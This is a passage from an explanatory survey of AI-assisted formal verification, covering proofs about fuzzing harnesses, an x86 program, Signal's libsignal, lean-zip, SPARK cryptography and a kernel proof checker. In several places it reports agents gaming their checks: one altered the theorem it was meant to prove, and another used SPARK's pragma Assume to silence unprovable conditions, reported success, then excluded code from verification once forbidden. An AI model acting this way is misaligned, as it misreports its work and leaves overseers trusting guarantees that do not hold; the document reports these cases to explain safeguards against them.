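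Most users run a different build of a library from the one the proof describes. As Leip notes, Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that people mostly run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors and link them dynamically to glibc, the usual C library on Linux. A dynamically linked program loads its libraries when it starts, and their versions can differ between computers. Ordinary releases also leave out the sanitizers' checks. A source-level bug that the proof excludes is very likely absent from the x86 release too, but that release could still contain a bug that the compiler introduces only on x86. The proof removes the need to trust the compiler only for the build it describes, so people who run other builds must still trust it.

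The limit that matters most is that the theorem covers only what the harness does. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with an invented library that reads data from a stream in pieces. The library keeps the length of the stream in cap and the current position in pos. When a program asks for len bytes, the library does the following:

```
if len > cap then len := cap
copy len bytes, starting at position pos
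pos := pos + len
```

The first line compares len with cap, but it should compare len with cap − pos, the number of bytes that remain. A typical harness opens the stream, reads once and closes it. Since pos is 0 during that read, cap − pos equals cap and the check is correct. The theorem that this harness does not crash is therefore true for every input, and Claude could prove it. But if a program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, pos is 40 on the second read. The check still passes because 40 is less than 64, and the library copies bytes 40 to 79, running 16 bytes past the end.

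To find out how much this matters in practice, Lim and colleagues looked at 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs were public. They counted the functions that each library offers to other programs and the share of them that appear in the harness. They then had AI agents write broader "verification harnesses", which treat the input bytes as instructions for calling the library's functions in any permitted order. These are some of the results:

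| Library | Lines of code | Functions in the fuzzing harness | Functions in the verification harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| cJSON | 4,002 | 6.5% | 100% |
| bzip2 | 5,871 | 33.3% | 100% |
| zlib | 17,445 | 58.0% | 93.2% |
| libpcap | 46,453 | 9.4% | 88.7% |
| Average of all 29 | | 22.1% | 89.3% |

The low percentages overstate the gap in one way, because a single call to a parser can run most of the code that handles untrusted data, which is the code attackers can most easily reach. The many functions that the harness omits may only build or print data that the program already trusts. The percentages also understate the gap in another way, because a harness that calls every function might still call them in only one order.

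Lim and colleagues found new bugs in this gap when they used their verification harnesses for ordinary fuzzing. They have published the harnesses as a challenge for others to prove safe, which will be harder than proving the originals safe. In the stream example, the agent would have to show that every function preserves the invariant pos ≤ cap, so that it holds after any number of calls. The faulty read breaks this invariant by leaving pos at 80.

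A verification harness may cover fewer uses of a library than it seems to. The harness that Lim and colleagues print for their example allows only one open stream at a time, although they list having several open streams as a legal use of the library. They also left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two large cryptographic libraries, because each has more than 2,000 functions and people could not have properly reviewed a harness that large.

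Outsiders can check some of the original study. EconoTimes reports that the published material includes the theorems that Claude failed to prove, parts of the trusted base, and proofs for programs that needed no changes.

### A proof about an x86 program

Eight days after the study appeared, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 published a proof about a program for x86, the processor family found in most servers and many laptops. They began the work in mid-September 2026, using AI models with human guidance. Leip believes it is the first published machine-checked proof about a complete run of an x86 Linux program that includes glibc.

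Much of the difficulty lies in code that the programmer never sees. Before a C program's own code runs, the C library sets up memory and other resources. On x86, glibc runs about ten times as many distinct instructions during this setup as musl does on RISC-V. It also chooses among several versions of common routines to suit the processor. The musl version of strcmp, which compares two pieces of text, has 14 instructions and 4 branches when compiled for RISC-V. The version that glibc chose on Zellic's machine has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, and some of its instructions process many bytes at once.

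| | Anthropic and Theorem | Zellic and V12 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | RISC-V | 64-bit x86 |
| C library | musl | glibc |
| Proof assistant | Rocq | Lean |
| Programs | 239 harnesses | One, from launch to exit |
| Linking | Static | Static |
| Threads | One | One |
| Memory | A fixed budget | Linux grants the program's requests |

Zellic's theorem guarantees that every run that reaches the programmer's code finishes in a specified way, but it allows the program to crash or get stuck earlier, while glibc is setting up. It also assumes the exact processor model of the developers' own machine. On a different processor, glibc might choose another version of strcmp, and someone would have to write a proof for that version too.

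The x86 proof shows that AI-assisted verification can handle the processor and C library that many people use, though so far for one program rather than 123 libraries. Neither project has covered dynamic linking or multithreading yet, and most large programs depend on both.

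## Proving that Signal's code keeps messages secret

A messaging app can run for years without crashing and still send messages that an eavesdropper can read, so ruling this out takes theorems about secrecy. In November 2026, Google DeepMind published such theorems about libsignal, Signal's encryption library. Chaudhuri and colleagues call their proofs the first to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

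### The handshake

Two people who want to exchange encrypted messages need a shared key, and they have to agree on it over a network that an attacker can read. The classic solution is the Diffie–Hellman exchange, which starts with a public prime p and a public number g. Alice picks a secret a and sends gᵃ mod p, Bob picks a secret b and sends gᵇ mod p, and both can then compute the shared key gᵃᵇ mod p. With p = 23, g = 5, a = 7 and b = 9, Alice sends 17, Bob sends 11, and both compute 7. An eavesdropper sees 17 and 11 but needs a or b to compute the key. With numbers as large as those used in practice, no known method lets an ordinary computer find a or b in a reasonable time. Signal uses a version of this exchange based on elliptic curves.

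Signal's handshake, PQXDH, combines several of these exchanges. Bob uploads some public keys to Signal's server in advance, signed with his long-term identity key, so Alice can start a conversation while he is offline. She combines her own keys with his to get up to four Diffie–Hellman results, d₁ to d₄. She also uses another of Bob's public keys to send him a random secret s, protected by Kyber, the scheme behind the ML-KEM standard. The shared key is

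K = KDF(d₁, d₂, d₃, d₄, s)

where KDF, a key derivation function, scrambles its inputs so thoroughly that someone who lacks even one of them learns nothing useful about K. A large quantum computer could work out d₁ to d₄ from the public keys. It should not be able to work out s, so K should stay secret even then.

### The Triple Ratchet

If Alice and Bob used K for every message, a single theft would expose the whole conversation. Signal therefore keeps replacing its keys. From the current chain key cᵢ, each phone computes

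(cᵢ₊₁, mᵢ) = KDF(cᵢ)

Signal uses each message key mᵢ for one message and then deletes both mᵢ and the chain key cᵢ. An attacker who copies c₅ can compute m₅, m₆ and so on, but cannot run the key-derivation function backwards to get c₄.

This chain doesn't protect later messages, which the thief can read until something unpredictable enters the calculation. Signal's second ratchet adds that unpredictability by having the phones exchange fresh Diffie–Hellman keys as the conversation goes back and forth, and mix the results into the chain. A third ratchet, SPQR, does the same with ML-KEM. Because ML-KEM's public keys are more than a thousand bytes long, SPQR sends them in pieces over many messages. The final key for each message depends on both the Diffie–Hellman and the ML-KEM ratchets, so an attacker has to break both.

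We can now define the main security properties more exactly. Suppose an attacker steals the keys on Alice's phone at time t.

- *Forward secrecy* means that messages from before t stay secret, provided the phone has deleted their keys.
- *Post-compromise security* means that messages become secret again at some time after t, once Alice and Bob have completed a fresh key exchange without interference from the attacker.
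- *Authentication* means that if Bob's phone accepts a message as Alice's, then Alice's phone sent that message to him earlier. The guarantee lapses while the attacker holds the keys needed to impersonate her.

Forward secrecy protects encrypted messages that an attacker recorded from the network before stealing the phone. It doesn't help if those messages are still readable on the phone.

### How AlphaProof Code works

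DeepMind's AlphaProof Code divides the work between people, AI agents and Lean's proof checker. People and an agent first write the specification together. DeepMind's researchers used several AI models to turn Signal's security goals into Lean statements, and human experts reviewed every statement.

The second ingredient is a machine model of AArch64, the 64-bit Arm instruction set that most phones use. The model has to define what each instruction in the program does. For example, the instruction

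```
add x0, x1, x2
```

sets register x0 to (x1 + x2) mod 2⁶⁴, moves on to the next instruction and leaves everything else alone. Small details matter. If an instruction writes to only the lower half of a register, an AArch64 processor sets the upper half to zero. A model that left the upper half unchanged would describe a different machine, and a theorem about that machine might be false of a real phone.

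A team of proof agents, running on the Gemini Carbon model, then works on the proofs without human help. The last component, a gatekeeper, accepts a proof only if Lean confirms that it proves the approved specification, which the agents cannot change. This guards against the problem Spiwack had when his coding agent altered the statement it was supposed to prove. Without these safeguards, an agent trying to finish could weaken "no attacker learns the key" to "no attacker who sends nothing learns the key", and Lean would accept a correct proof of the weaker theorem.

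### From machine instructions to secret messages

The definition of forward secrecy refers to people, messages and stolen keys, whereas a processor moves numbers between registers and memory. A proof that connects the two has to work in layers, and one step of the ratchet shows how this can be done.

The lowest-level statement in the proof is about a stretch of machine code. If the 32 bytes at some address hold the chain key c when the processor enters the function, then when the function returns, those bytes hold the next chain key, another area of memory holds the message key, and everything else the program needs is intact. The agents can prove this from the machine model, one instruction at a time, using invariants for the loops.

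The next layer describes the code in protocol steps instead of bytes. The function becomes a single step, "advance the chain", and other functions become "check the signature" or "encrypt the message". The proof then has to show refinement, as in the seL4 proof, meaning that every run of the program matches a run of the protocol with the same messages on the network.

Only the top layer deals with attackers. It shows that no run of the protocol breaks the security property. Together the layers give

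every run of the program matches a run of the protocol
no run of the protocol reveals the key
therefore no run of the program reveals the key

The seL4 team found that refinement does not automatically preserve confidentiality, so proving that the code refines the protocol may not show that the code keeps messages secret. Refinement is enough in the symbolic model, because secrecy there is a property of single runs. The computational model defines secrecy in terms of probabilities, so matching individual runs is not enough. One solution is to prove that the program and the protocol produce exactly the same messages whenever they start from the same keys and random numbers. An attacker then sees the same thing in both cases and has the same chance of success.

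The lower layers catch errors that an analysis of the design cannot. Suppose the code computed the new chain key correctly but stored it in the wrong place, so the next message reused the old key. The protocol's design would still be secure, but the statement about the function would be false, so its proof would fail.

### Two models and two attackers

Chaudhuri and colleagues used both models of cryptography, for different purposes. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the computational proofs cover the handshake and the Triple Ratchet together. These proofs show that messages are confidential and authentic, with forward secrecy and post-compromise security, against attackers with ordinary computers.

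These results depend on assumptions about the cryptographic building blocks. In simplified form, a computational theorem about a messaging protocol typically limits the attacker's advantage like this:

advantage ≤ q × (ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃)

Here q is the number of sessions, and the three ε terms are the best possible advantages against the key exchange, the KDF and the cipher. With 2⁴⁰ sessions and 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for each term, the limit is about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁸. If someone breaks the cipher, ε₃ becomes large, and the theorem remains true but no longer guarantees secrecy.

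A separate symbolic proof shows that the handshake key stays secret from an attacker who records messages today and gets a quantum computer later. A common way to model this is to let the attacker learn x from gˣ once the handshake is over. The attacker can then compute d₁ to d₄ but still lacks s.

The result covers only attackers who get a quantum computer after the handshake. Bob signs his public keys with an elliptic-curve key, so an attacker who had a quantum computer during the handshake could forge his signature and send Alice a false Kyber key. Alice would then share s with the attacker. No proof could rule this out, because it is a weakness of the current protocol. The symbolic result also assumes perfect ciphers, so it gives weaker evidence than a computational proof of the same property would.

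### Six and a half million lines

The agents generated about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine model that people have to trust. Google's announcement gives two other figures. The short summary attached to the web page by Kohli and Chaudhuri gives "over three million lines", while the announcement's text gives "over six million". *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the latter. Google doesn't explain the difference, but most likely someone wrote the summary from an earlier count and did not update it. All three figures can be true, but 6.5 million is the most precise.

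Lean checks the proofs, so for the most part nobody has to read them. People still need to review the trusted lines, but there is only one for every 250 lines of proof.

The trusted part is 26,000 lines, about three times as long as the original seL4 kernel, which is a lot to get right. DeepMind's agents audited all 6.5 million lines of the work and flagged about 1% for human experts to look at again. That is about 65,000 lines, more than the whole trusted part. The audit helps people decide where to look, but the AI agents that chose what to flag could have missed a subtle mistake in a definition.

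The project took four weeks and produced an average of more than 230,000 lines of proof a day, although some of that time went into specifications. The proof is also long compared with those in Anthropic's work on open-source libraries, which averaged about 750,000 lines of Rocq per harness. The comparison is rough because different proof assistants need different amounts of text, but a harder property and a more complicated program would both likely lengthen the proof.

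The method is fast, but Google told the magazine Wired that it takes a great deal of computing power. According to VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026), Chaudhuri added that there was "a long distance to go" before the method could cover all the world's software.

### Two old bugs

DeepMind found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of Signal it examined. This could mean that the code is good, or that the specification is too weak to expose problems. To test the second possibility, the team reintroduced two bugs that Signal had fixed long ago, each in a separate copy of the program.

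In both cases AlphaProof Code produced a machine-checked proof that the altered program was insecure. This is much better evidence than a failed search for a security proof. A security theorem of this type has the form

for every run: the attacker does not break the property

To refute the claim that a program is secure, the agent has to prove that the attacker succeeds in at least one run. Once Lean accepts that proof, further searching cannot produce a valid proof that the faulty program is secure.

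The test shows that the specification is strong enough to exclude at least these two mistakes. But the test is small, and the researchers knew about both bugs in advance, so it reveals little about how well the system would find unknown ones. Both bugs also violated theorems in the symbolic model, as EconoTimes notes, so the test did not cover the more detailed computational definitions. Researchers could run a broader test by inserting many artificial errors and counting how many make a theorem false.

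### What the binary contains

The theorems are about a small command-line program that uses libsignal to set up one-to-one sessions and exchange messages. The team compiled libsignal (version 0.105.4, according to VPNLab) together with the spqr library for 64-bit Arm Linux, using the standard Rust compiler. Like the fuzzing harnesses in Anthropic's study, the program limits the proof to the parts of the library that it uses.

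The proof does not cover group chats or the use of one account on several devices. It also excludes key generation. Every theorem assumes that the keys are random, and if a fault made them predictable, an attacker could compute them without breaking any of the cryptography. The proof does not cover leaks through timing or power consumption either, so it does not show that the code is constant-time.

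The Android and iOS apps are different programs from the one in the proof. Chaudhuri and colleagues expect their results to apply if the apps run the protocol code unchanged. This is more reasonable than it would be for Anthropic's RISC-V proofs, because phones use the same instruction set as DeepMind's program. But the apps are built separately, and their own code controls when they call the library and what they do with the decrypted messages.

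The work did not cover WhatsApp's software, although some press reports extended the result to WhatsApp, which also uses the Signal protocol. DeepMind's theorems would still hold if WhatsApp's code contained a mistake. Signal's chief technology officer, Ehren Kret, claimed more modestly that the work gave Signal "even greater confidence" in its own code.

### Proving the source code instead

DeepMind's work partly built on earlier human verification of Signal. Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues had analysed PQXDH with two automated provers, one symbolic and one computational. They found gaps in the first written specification, which Signal then corrected. That analysis covered the design, while other projects have verified parts of the source code.

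One of them concerns SPQR, the newest ratchet. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes how the verification company worked with Signal's developers while they were still writing the code. A tool called hax translates the Rust source into F\*, a language for proofs, and Cryspen helped prove that the code does not panic. Cryspen also supplied SPQR's implementation of ML-KEM, which it had verified for functional correctness and for "secret independence", a source-code version of the constant-time requirement. Secret independence covers part of what DeepMind left out, although a compiler can still introduce a leak.

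Microsoft and several other groups use a different translator, Aeneas, which turns Rust into Lean. It takes advantage of Rust's ownership rules. At any moment, only one part of a program may change a given piece of data, and no other part may be reading it. Consider a function that adds one to a number in memory:

```
fn step(x: &mut u32) { *x = *x + 1; }
```

In slightly simplified form, Aeneas translates it to

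```
def step (x : U32) : Result U32 := x + 1
```

The Rust function changes x in place, while the Lean function takes the old value and returns the new one, or an error if the sum does not fit in 32 bits. The agent therefore doesn't have to reason about memory. At machine level, it would have to prove that writing to x leaves all other data unchanged, but here Rust's compiler has already ruled out that interference.

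This makes the proofs much shorter, but the user has to trust Aeneas, the Rust compiler and the ownership checker. The checker can itself be verified. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, reports that the computer scientist Ilya Sergey verified the corresponding checker for Move, a language for smart contracts. This took 27 working days with Claude's help, compared with an estimated five or six months without AI. Claude handled routine cases and repairs, but Sergey had to devise the new proof strategies.

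Ho and colleagues used Aeneas in their proofs about ML-KEM. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes the same method for new Rust code in the company's SymCrypt library. Developers can write that code in a style that suits the tools, whereas DeepMind had to work with libsignal's existing code.

Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, applied a similar method to production code at the company Runtime Verification. They translated the Rust code into Lean with either Aeneas or hax and took their mathematical definitions from existing Lean libraries. Two commercial AI systems, Harmonic's Aristotle and Logical Intelligence's Aleph, wrote the proofs. Lean checks the proofs but not the translation, so a translation error would result in a correct proof about the wrong program.

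### Signal Shot

Signal Shot is a public project that aims to use these methods on Signal as a whole. Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO announced it in April 2026, and anyone can join. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) gives the goal as verifying the Signal protocol and its Rust implementation. Cryspen's *Software Verification in Lean* (2026) describes a larger target that includes the Signal app, and Cryspen intends to contribute. De Moura says the plan is to translate the Rust code with Aeneas and then prove it correct with the help of AI.

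In slides about the project, Max Tegmark of the Beneficial AI Foundation and his colleagues treat verifying protocols and verifying individual functions as separate stages. Later stages connect the two and deal with session management.

An example from the slides shows what the work on functions involves. Signal's elliptic-curve arithmetic uses numbers modulo p = 2²⁵⁵ − 19, which are too large for one register. The Rust library curve25519-dalek stores each as five 64-bit numbers, a₀ to a₄, with the value

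a₀ + 2⁵¹a₁ + 2¹⁰²a₂ + 2¹⁵³a₃ + 2²⁰⁴a₄

After some calculations the five parts can grow beyond 51 bits, and a function has to shrink them without changing the value modulo p. To do so, it splits each part into its lowest 51 bits and a carry, so that aᵢ = rᵢ + 2⁵¹cᵢ, and adds each carry to the next part. The top part has no next one, so the function multiplies its carry by 19 and adds it at the bottom. The new parts are

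r₀ + 19c₄, r₁ + c₀, r₂ + c₁, r₃ + c₂, r₄ + c₃

The first four carries move to a new place without changing their contribution to the value. The last carry contributes 2²⁵⁵c₄ before the move and 19c₄ after it, so the value falls by (2²⁵⁵ − 19)c₄. This is c₄ times p, so the remainder modulo p does not change. The theorem needs no precondition, because each carry has at most 13 bits and none of the sums can overflow.

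AI agents prove this kind of fact well, and Signal's code depends on many like it. But even a thousand such theorems would not show that anyone's messages are secret, because a program could do all its arithmetic correctly and still send the key to the wrong person. Signal Shot therefore needs a stage that connects functions to protocols, as DeepMind did for its own program.

Signal Shot is still useful after DeepMind's result because source-level theorems can apply to every build of the code, as long as the compiler is correct. Developers can also read the theorems alongside the functions they describe. DeepMind has released its specifications and proofs, so Signal Shot may be able to reuse some of the definitions.

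### Watching the real apps

Signal Shot's last stage, session management, matters because the guarantees above apply to a single session, and a conversation can contain several. If Bob reinstalls the app, for example, his phone and Alice's have to start a new session, and the app may keep older ones so that it can still read delayed messages. If an attacker has copied the keys of an old session, fresh key exchanges in the new session don't repair the old one. The attacker may then be able to return to the conversation if Alice's phone still accepts messages from the old session.

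Said and colleagues reproduced this weakness in their study of Signal and WhatsApp. Proving that libsignal implements the ratchet correctly would not fix it, because the weakness lies in how the app chooses between sessions.

They also monitored the real apps, recording what each app did as it ran and checking whether the model permits that sequence of actions. For example, if the model allows each message key to decrypt only one message, the monitor would raise an alarm when an app used a key twice. Monitoring is especially useful for WhatsApp because its source code is not public, so outsiders cannot translate it into Lean.

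A monitor checks only the runs that happen, so it has the same basic limitation as testing. But it covers the app that people use, including the code around the protocol library.

The different approaches complement one another:

| Work | What it examines | Main result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | A compiled program using libsignal | Secrecy and authentication for one-to-one sessions | The apps, groups, key generation and timing |
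| Cryspen | Rust code for SPQR and ML-KEM | No panics; for ML-KEM, also correct output and secret independence | The compiler and the rest of the protocol |
| Signal Shot | Signal's protocol and Rust code | In progress | The compiler and the translation to Lean |
| Said and colleagues | Models and running copies of Signal and WhatsApp | Proofs about the models, and checks on the apps | Behaviour that the monitor did not observe |

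In principle, the machine-code method could also work on WhatsApp, because it does not need the source code. Someone would have to specify what WhatsApp's own session management is supposed to guarantee, and verify a much larger program without the names and structure that source code provides.

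## Writing new programs together with their proofs

The proofs about Signal and the OSS-Fuzz libraries had to fit code that people had written without planning to verify it. An agent that writes a new program can choose data structures and control flow that make the proof easier.

The loop that copied n bytes of an m-byte message needed an invariant, conditions on every read and write, and the assumption that the two buffers did not overlap. A Lean program could hold the message as a list and replace the whole loop with

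dst := src.take n

This returns the first n bytes, or the entire message if n is larger than m. Lean's library already has a proof that the result contains min(n, m) elements. No read can go past the end of the message, and there is no second buffer to overwrite, so most of the conditions no longer apply. But a list takes more memory than a block of bytes and is slower to process.

In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) measured how much this freedom helps. They translated 43 software projects into Lean and gave agents 90 minutes to prove a fixed set of specifications for each one, once with supplied code and once with code the agents wrote themselves. They found five cases in which an agent had replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one. The agents proved all 250 specifications in those cases, but only 201 when they had to use the supplied code.

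The researchers picked those five cases by hand, and letting agents write their own code made little difference over the whole experiment. Out of 172 pairings of an agent with a project, 13 succeeded fully only when the agent wrote the code, and 17 only when it did not. Changing one function can break proofs in other files. Agents also tended to settle on their code early, and when a proof got stuck they kept working on it instead of simplifying the program. The strongest agent, which used GPT-5.5, finished 27 projects when it wrote its own code and 25 when it did not.

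### A compression library in Lean

zlib is a C library as well as a compression format, and countless programs include it. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, an engineer at the Lean FRO, had Claude rewrite it in Lean with very little guidance. De Moura describes the steps in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* Claude wrote a plain, readable implementation of the format, checked it against the original library's tests, and then proved theorems about it. The last step, a faster version with a proof that it matches the plain one, was still unfinished when de Moura wrote.

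The main theorem about the new library, lean-zip, is that compressing data and then decompressing it always gives back the original. In symbols, for every byte string x shorter than 2³⁰ bytes (1 GiB) and every compression level ℓ,

decompress(compress(x, ℓ)) = ok x

where "ok x" means that the decompressor reports no error and returns x. The theorem excludes any mistake in the code that would lose or alter data on the way through, such as a repeated passage copied from one byte too far back. It also excludes a decompressor that wrongly rejects the compressor's output.

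The limit of 1 GiB has nothing to do with compression. Lean normally accepts a recursive function only with evidence that it terminates, and one way to provide this is to give the function a counter, known as fuel, that falls at every step. The proof must then show that the fuel never runs out too early, and Claude chose a limit for which it could show this. Later slides on Lean's website give a version in which the caller chooses the limit M:

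if x has at most M bytes, then decompress(compress(x, ℓ), M) = ok x

Such a limit could protect a server from a small file that expands to fill its memory. But the theorem only guarantees that the limit doesn't interfere with decompressing data that fits within it, so the theorem would still hold if the decompressor ignored the limit M.

More importantly for security, the round-trip theorem covers only compressed data that lean-zip produced. An attacker can send any file, and the theorem does not determine what the decompressor does with one that no compressor would write. The theorem also does not establish that lean-zip follows the zlib format. If the compressor and decompressor both wrote bits in the wrong order, the round trip would still succeed, but lean-zip could not read files made by other programs. The evidence against such an error comes from the test suite. The proofs also leave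 out the code that reads ZIP archives and the runtime system beneath every Lean program, and *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports faults in both.

People had proved a theorem like this before. Senjak and Hofmann (2016), in *An implementation of Deflate in Coq*, wrote a mathematical specification of DEFLATE, the method at the core of zlib, because they found the official standard unclear in places. They then proved that their compressor and decompressor were inverses. In 2026, a general-purpose language model became able to do such work almost unaided.

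### Zstandard and the shape of the code

A smaller experiment shows more clearly how the proof can change the program. ImperialViolet's blog post *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a Lean decompressor for Zstandard, a newer compression format. Part of the format uses a table of 2ᵃ states, each with a symbol and two numbers, b and B. At each state, the decompressor outputs the symbol, reads b bits as a number v, and moves to state B + v.

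Language models proved that whenever the program succeeds in building such a table, the table has four properties:

1. It has exactly 2ᵃ states.
2. Each symbol has the number of states that its probability calls for.
3. B + v is less than 2ᵃ for every v that b bits can represent.
4. For each symbol in use and each possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there.

The third property guarantees that the next state is always in the table, so the decompressor's main loop can look it up without checking the index each time. The fourth ensures that a compressor always has exactly one way to encode the next step. In the post's 16-state example, the symbol B has five states, which lead to states 0–1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–11 and 12–15, so they cover every state once.

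Several models completed the proof in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription's allowance. But they had to change the code that builds the table, because the programmer had written much of it as a sequence of variable updates, which are harder to reason about in Lean. The theorems cover only the table, not the whole decompressor. The programmer did not publish the code.

### Security software in SPARK

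lean-zip relied on tests to show that it followed the zlib format. Philipp's project, completed in July 2026, made such tests part of the agents' working loop. The agents wrote about 76,000 lines of Ada and SPARK code from published standards, including encryption routines and programs for secure network connections. Their work had to pass four kinds of check:

- GNATprove had to prove every condition, in most cases only those for the absence of run-time errors.
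- Known-answer tests compared the output with published examples, byte for byte.
- Interoperability tests connected the programs to independent ones, such as OpenSSH and OpenSSL.
- Timing checks looked for signs that secret data affected how long selected cryptographic routines took.

When a check failed, the agent used the result to revise the code, the specification or the invariants. A human supervisor chose between designs and reviewed specifications but wrote no code or proofs.

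GNATprove proved 49,280 conditions in total. Philipp's figure includes 5,039 conditions for a hash map that a person wrote, leaving 44,241 for the agents' code. The total is a better measure of the work's scale than of its strength, since a condition may be as simple as "this index is in range".

GNATprove missed two defects. One was in the agent's encoder for FrodoKEM, a post-quantum scheme that comes in several sizes. The encoder always packed two bits into each coefficient, which is right for the smallest size but wrong for the larger ones. The code had no run-time errors and gave the expected output on the published examples for the smallest size. Only the examples for the larger sizes revealed the mistake.

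The other defect was the swapped pair of inputs in the SSH code. Two copies of the faulty program would have computed the same wrong keys and communicated without trouble. For the same reason, a round-trip theorem like lean-zip's would still have been true, so a test against someone else's program was essential.

The agent also cheated. SPARK's pragma Assume instruction makes GNATprove accept a fact without proof. In the copying example, assuming n ≤ m would let the faulty server pass. While working on ML-KEM, the agent used this instruction to silence conditions it could not prove, then reported success. After Philipp forbade the practice, the agent began to exclude pieces of code from verification. Some code, such as the part that handles network sockets, has to stay outside SPARK, so he could not ban exclusions automatically and still had to rely on human review.

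Based on FrodoKEM alone, Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less work than verifying comparable code by hand. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, for a similar implementation and proof, while Philipp spent about six hours supervising the agent, a factor of 40. Including the time spent on review and on writing instructions for the agent lowers the factor to about 20. An experienced developer might have worked faster, which would narrow the gap further. Both versions proved only the absence of run-time errors. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative. FrodoKEM, ML-KEM and the SSH program together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees.

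### A proof checker inside the Linux kernel

Some programs have to run where Lean cannot. Linux lets users load small programs, in a format called eBPF, into the running kernel after a built-in analyser has established that they are safe. The analyser rejects some harmless programs. For example, a program might write u bytes to an 800-byte buffer, then write at most 800 − u bytes directly after them. The second write ends no later than byte u + (800 − u) = 800. But the analyser tracks the two quantities separately and records only that each lies between 0 and 800. It therefore calculates that the total could reach 1,600 bytes and rejects the program.

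A system called BCF works around this by letting the user supply a proof. A solver outside the kernel finds the proof, which has 33 steps in this example, and a small checker inside the kernel verifies it. The kernel doesn't need to trust the solver, but a bug in the checker could let an attacker load a dangerous program.

Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (*Keel*, 2026) found 13 such bugs while formalising BCF's checker, which has about 5,000 lines of C. Some of the checker's algebraic rules were false, it accepted certain steps without checking them, and some of its code accessed memory out of bounds. The researchers forged proofs that the checker accepted.

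They then built a replacement, Keel. They first wrote the checker as a plain Lean program and proved that it accepts a proof only if the unsafe case is impossible. The Linux kernel cannot include Lean's runtime system, so they wrote a second version in a small subset of C that they had defined inside Lean, and proved that it refines the first. The result is about 6,600 lines of C with three guarantees:

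- It never accepts a false proof.
- It never performs an operation that C leaves undefined, and it frees all the memory it allocates.
- Its running time and memory use grow at most in proportion to the size of its input.

The third guarantee prevents an attacker from tying up the kernel with a small proof that takes a very long time to check. Keel starts with a budget proportional to the input's size and deducts from it before each operation whose running time depends on the input. This avoided a laborious analysis of every data structure to find the worst case. If the budget runs out, Keel rejects the proof. Rejection is always safe because the kernel then refuses to load the program. The budget is there largely to make the theorem provable, and a team verifying BCF's existing checker could not have relied on it.

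The guarantees still depend on the correctness of the analyser that generates the statements to be proved, the models of C and the kernel's functions, the tool that prints the C code, and the C compiler. Cai and colleagues present Keel as an advance in kernel security rather than AI, so it is evidence for designing code around its proof, but not of how well agents can do this.

### Translating from Rocq to Lean

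Keel's plain Lean program served as the specification for the C version. An existing program can also serve as the specification when an agent translates it into another language, because the translation only has to behave the same way as the original.

Theorem, Anthropic's partner in the OSS-Fuzz study, used this idea to translate 1,276 statements in *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on programming and proof, from Rocq to Lean. The translation, *lf-lean*, was published in February 2026 and does not cover the book's proofs. For each statement, an agent wrote a Lean version, a tool imported it back into Rocq, and the agent then had to prove in Rocq that the imported version was equivalent to the original.

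Defining "equivalent" took some care. Two data types A and B count as equivalent if there are functions to : A → B and from : B → A such that

from(to(a)) = a and to(from(b)) = b

for every a and b. This definition is too weak for theorems, because a proof of any true statement can stand in for a proof of any other. By that standard, "1 = 1" would be a valid translation of "this compiler is correct". Theorem therefore also required the parts of the two statements to correspond.

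The agents completed 1,237 statements, or 97%, without help. The remaining 39 included six very hard statements that held up the other 33. People solved those six in about 15 hours, and the agents then finished the rest. The agents needed the task divided up, with verified translations of everything a statement depended on. Models never succeeded when they had to translate more than nine of these dependencies at once.

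Theorem Labs estimates that human verification work was reduced more than 350-fold, comparing the 15 hours with an estimated 2.5 person-years. The 2.5 person-years is based on the median rate in earlier projects, 2,558 lines of verified code per person-year. Theorem Labs says it applied this rate to the 215,000 lines of equivalence proof, but that would give about 84 person-years. Applying it to the 6,000 lines of Rocq source would give roughly 2.5. Either way, the median comes from projects such as seL4, which were much harder than a textbook, and the 15 hours exclude the time spent building the translation system.

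*CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports a later, much larger translation, in which coding agents working in parallel ported the CompCert compiler to Lean in six weeks.

### The price in speed

Programs in Lean are usually much slower than the ones they would replace:

| Program | Compared with | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Zstandard decompressor in Lean | The standard zstd program | 10 times slower |
| lean-regex, a text-search library | An equivalent in Rust | 7 to 10 times slower |
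| 17 applications ported to Lean | The originals in C, C++, Go and Rust | About 7.6 times slower |
| The same 17 after proved improvements | The same originals | About 6.8 times slower |
| Keel, in C | BCF's checker | 1.3 times faster |

*How to speed up Lean programs* (pandaman, 2025) gives the figure for lean-regex, and *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) gives those for the 17 applications. The table suggests that the language and its runtime system account for most of the slowdown, since Keel has strong proofs and runs as ordinary C.

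Ye, Ghai and colleagues tried to recover some of the speed without losing correctness. Given a function f, an agent had to write a faster function f′ and prove

for every x: f(x) = f′(x)

so that nobody needed to write a separate specification. One function in their tests looks for the longest increasing sequence that can be picked out of a list. The original tries both taking and skipping each element, which can mean 2ⁿ possibilities for n elements. The agent's version builds a table in about n² steps. With 20 elements, that is 400 steps instead of about a million. The hard part was a lemma connecting each entry in the table to the original search.

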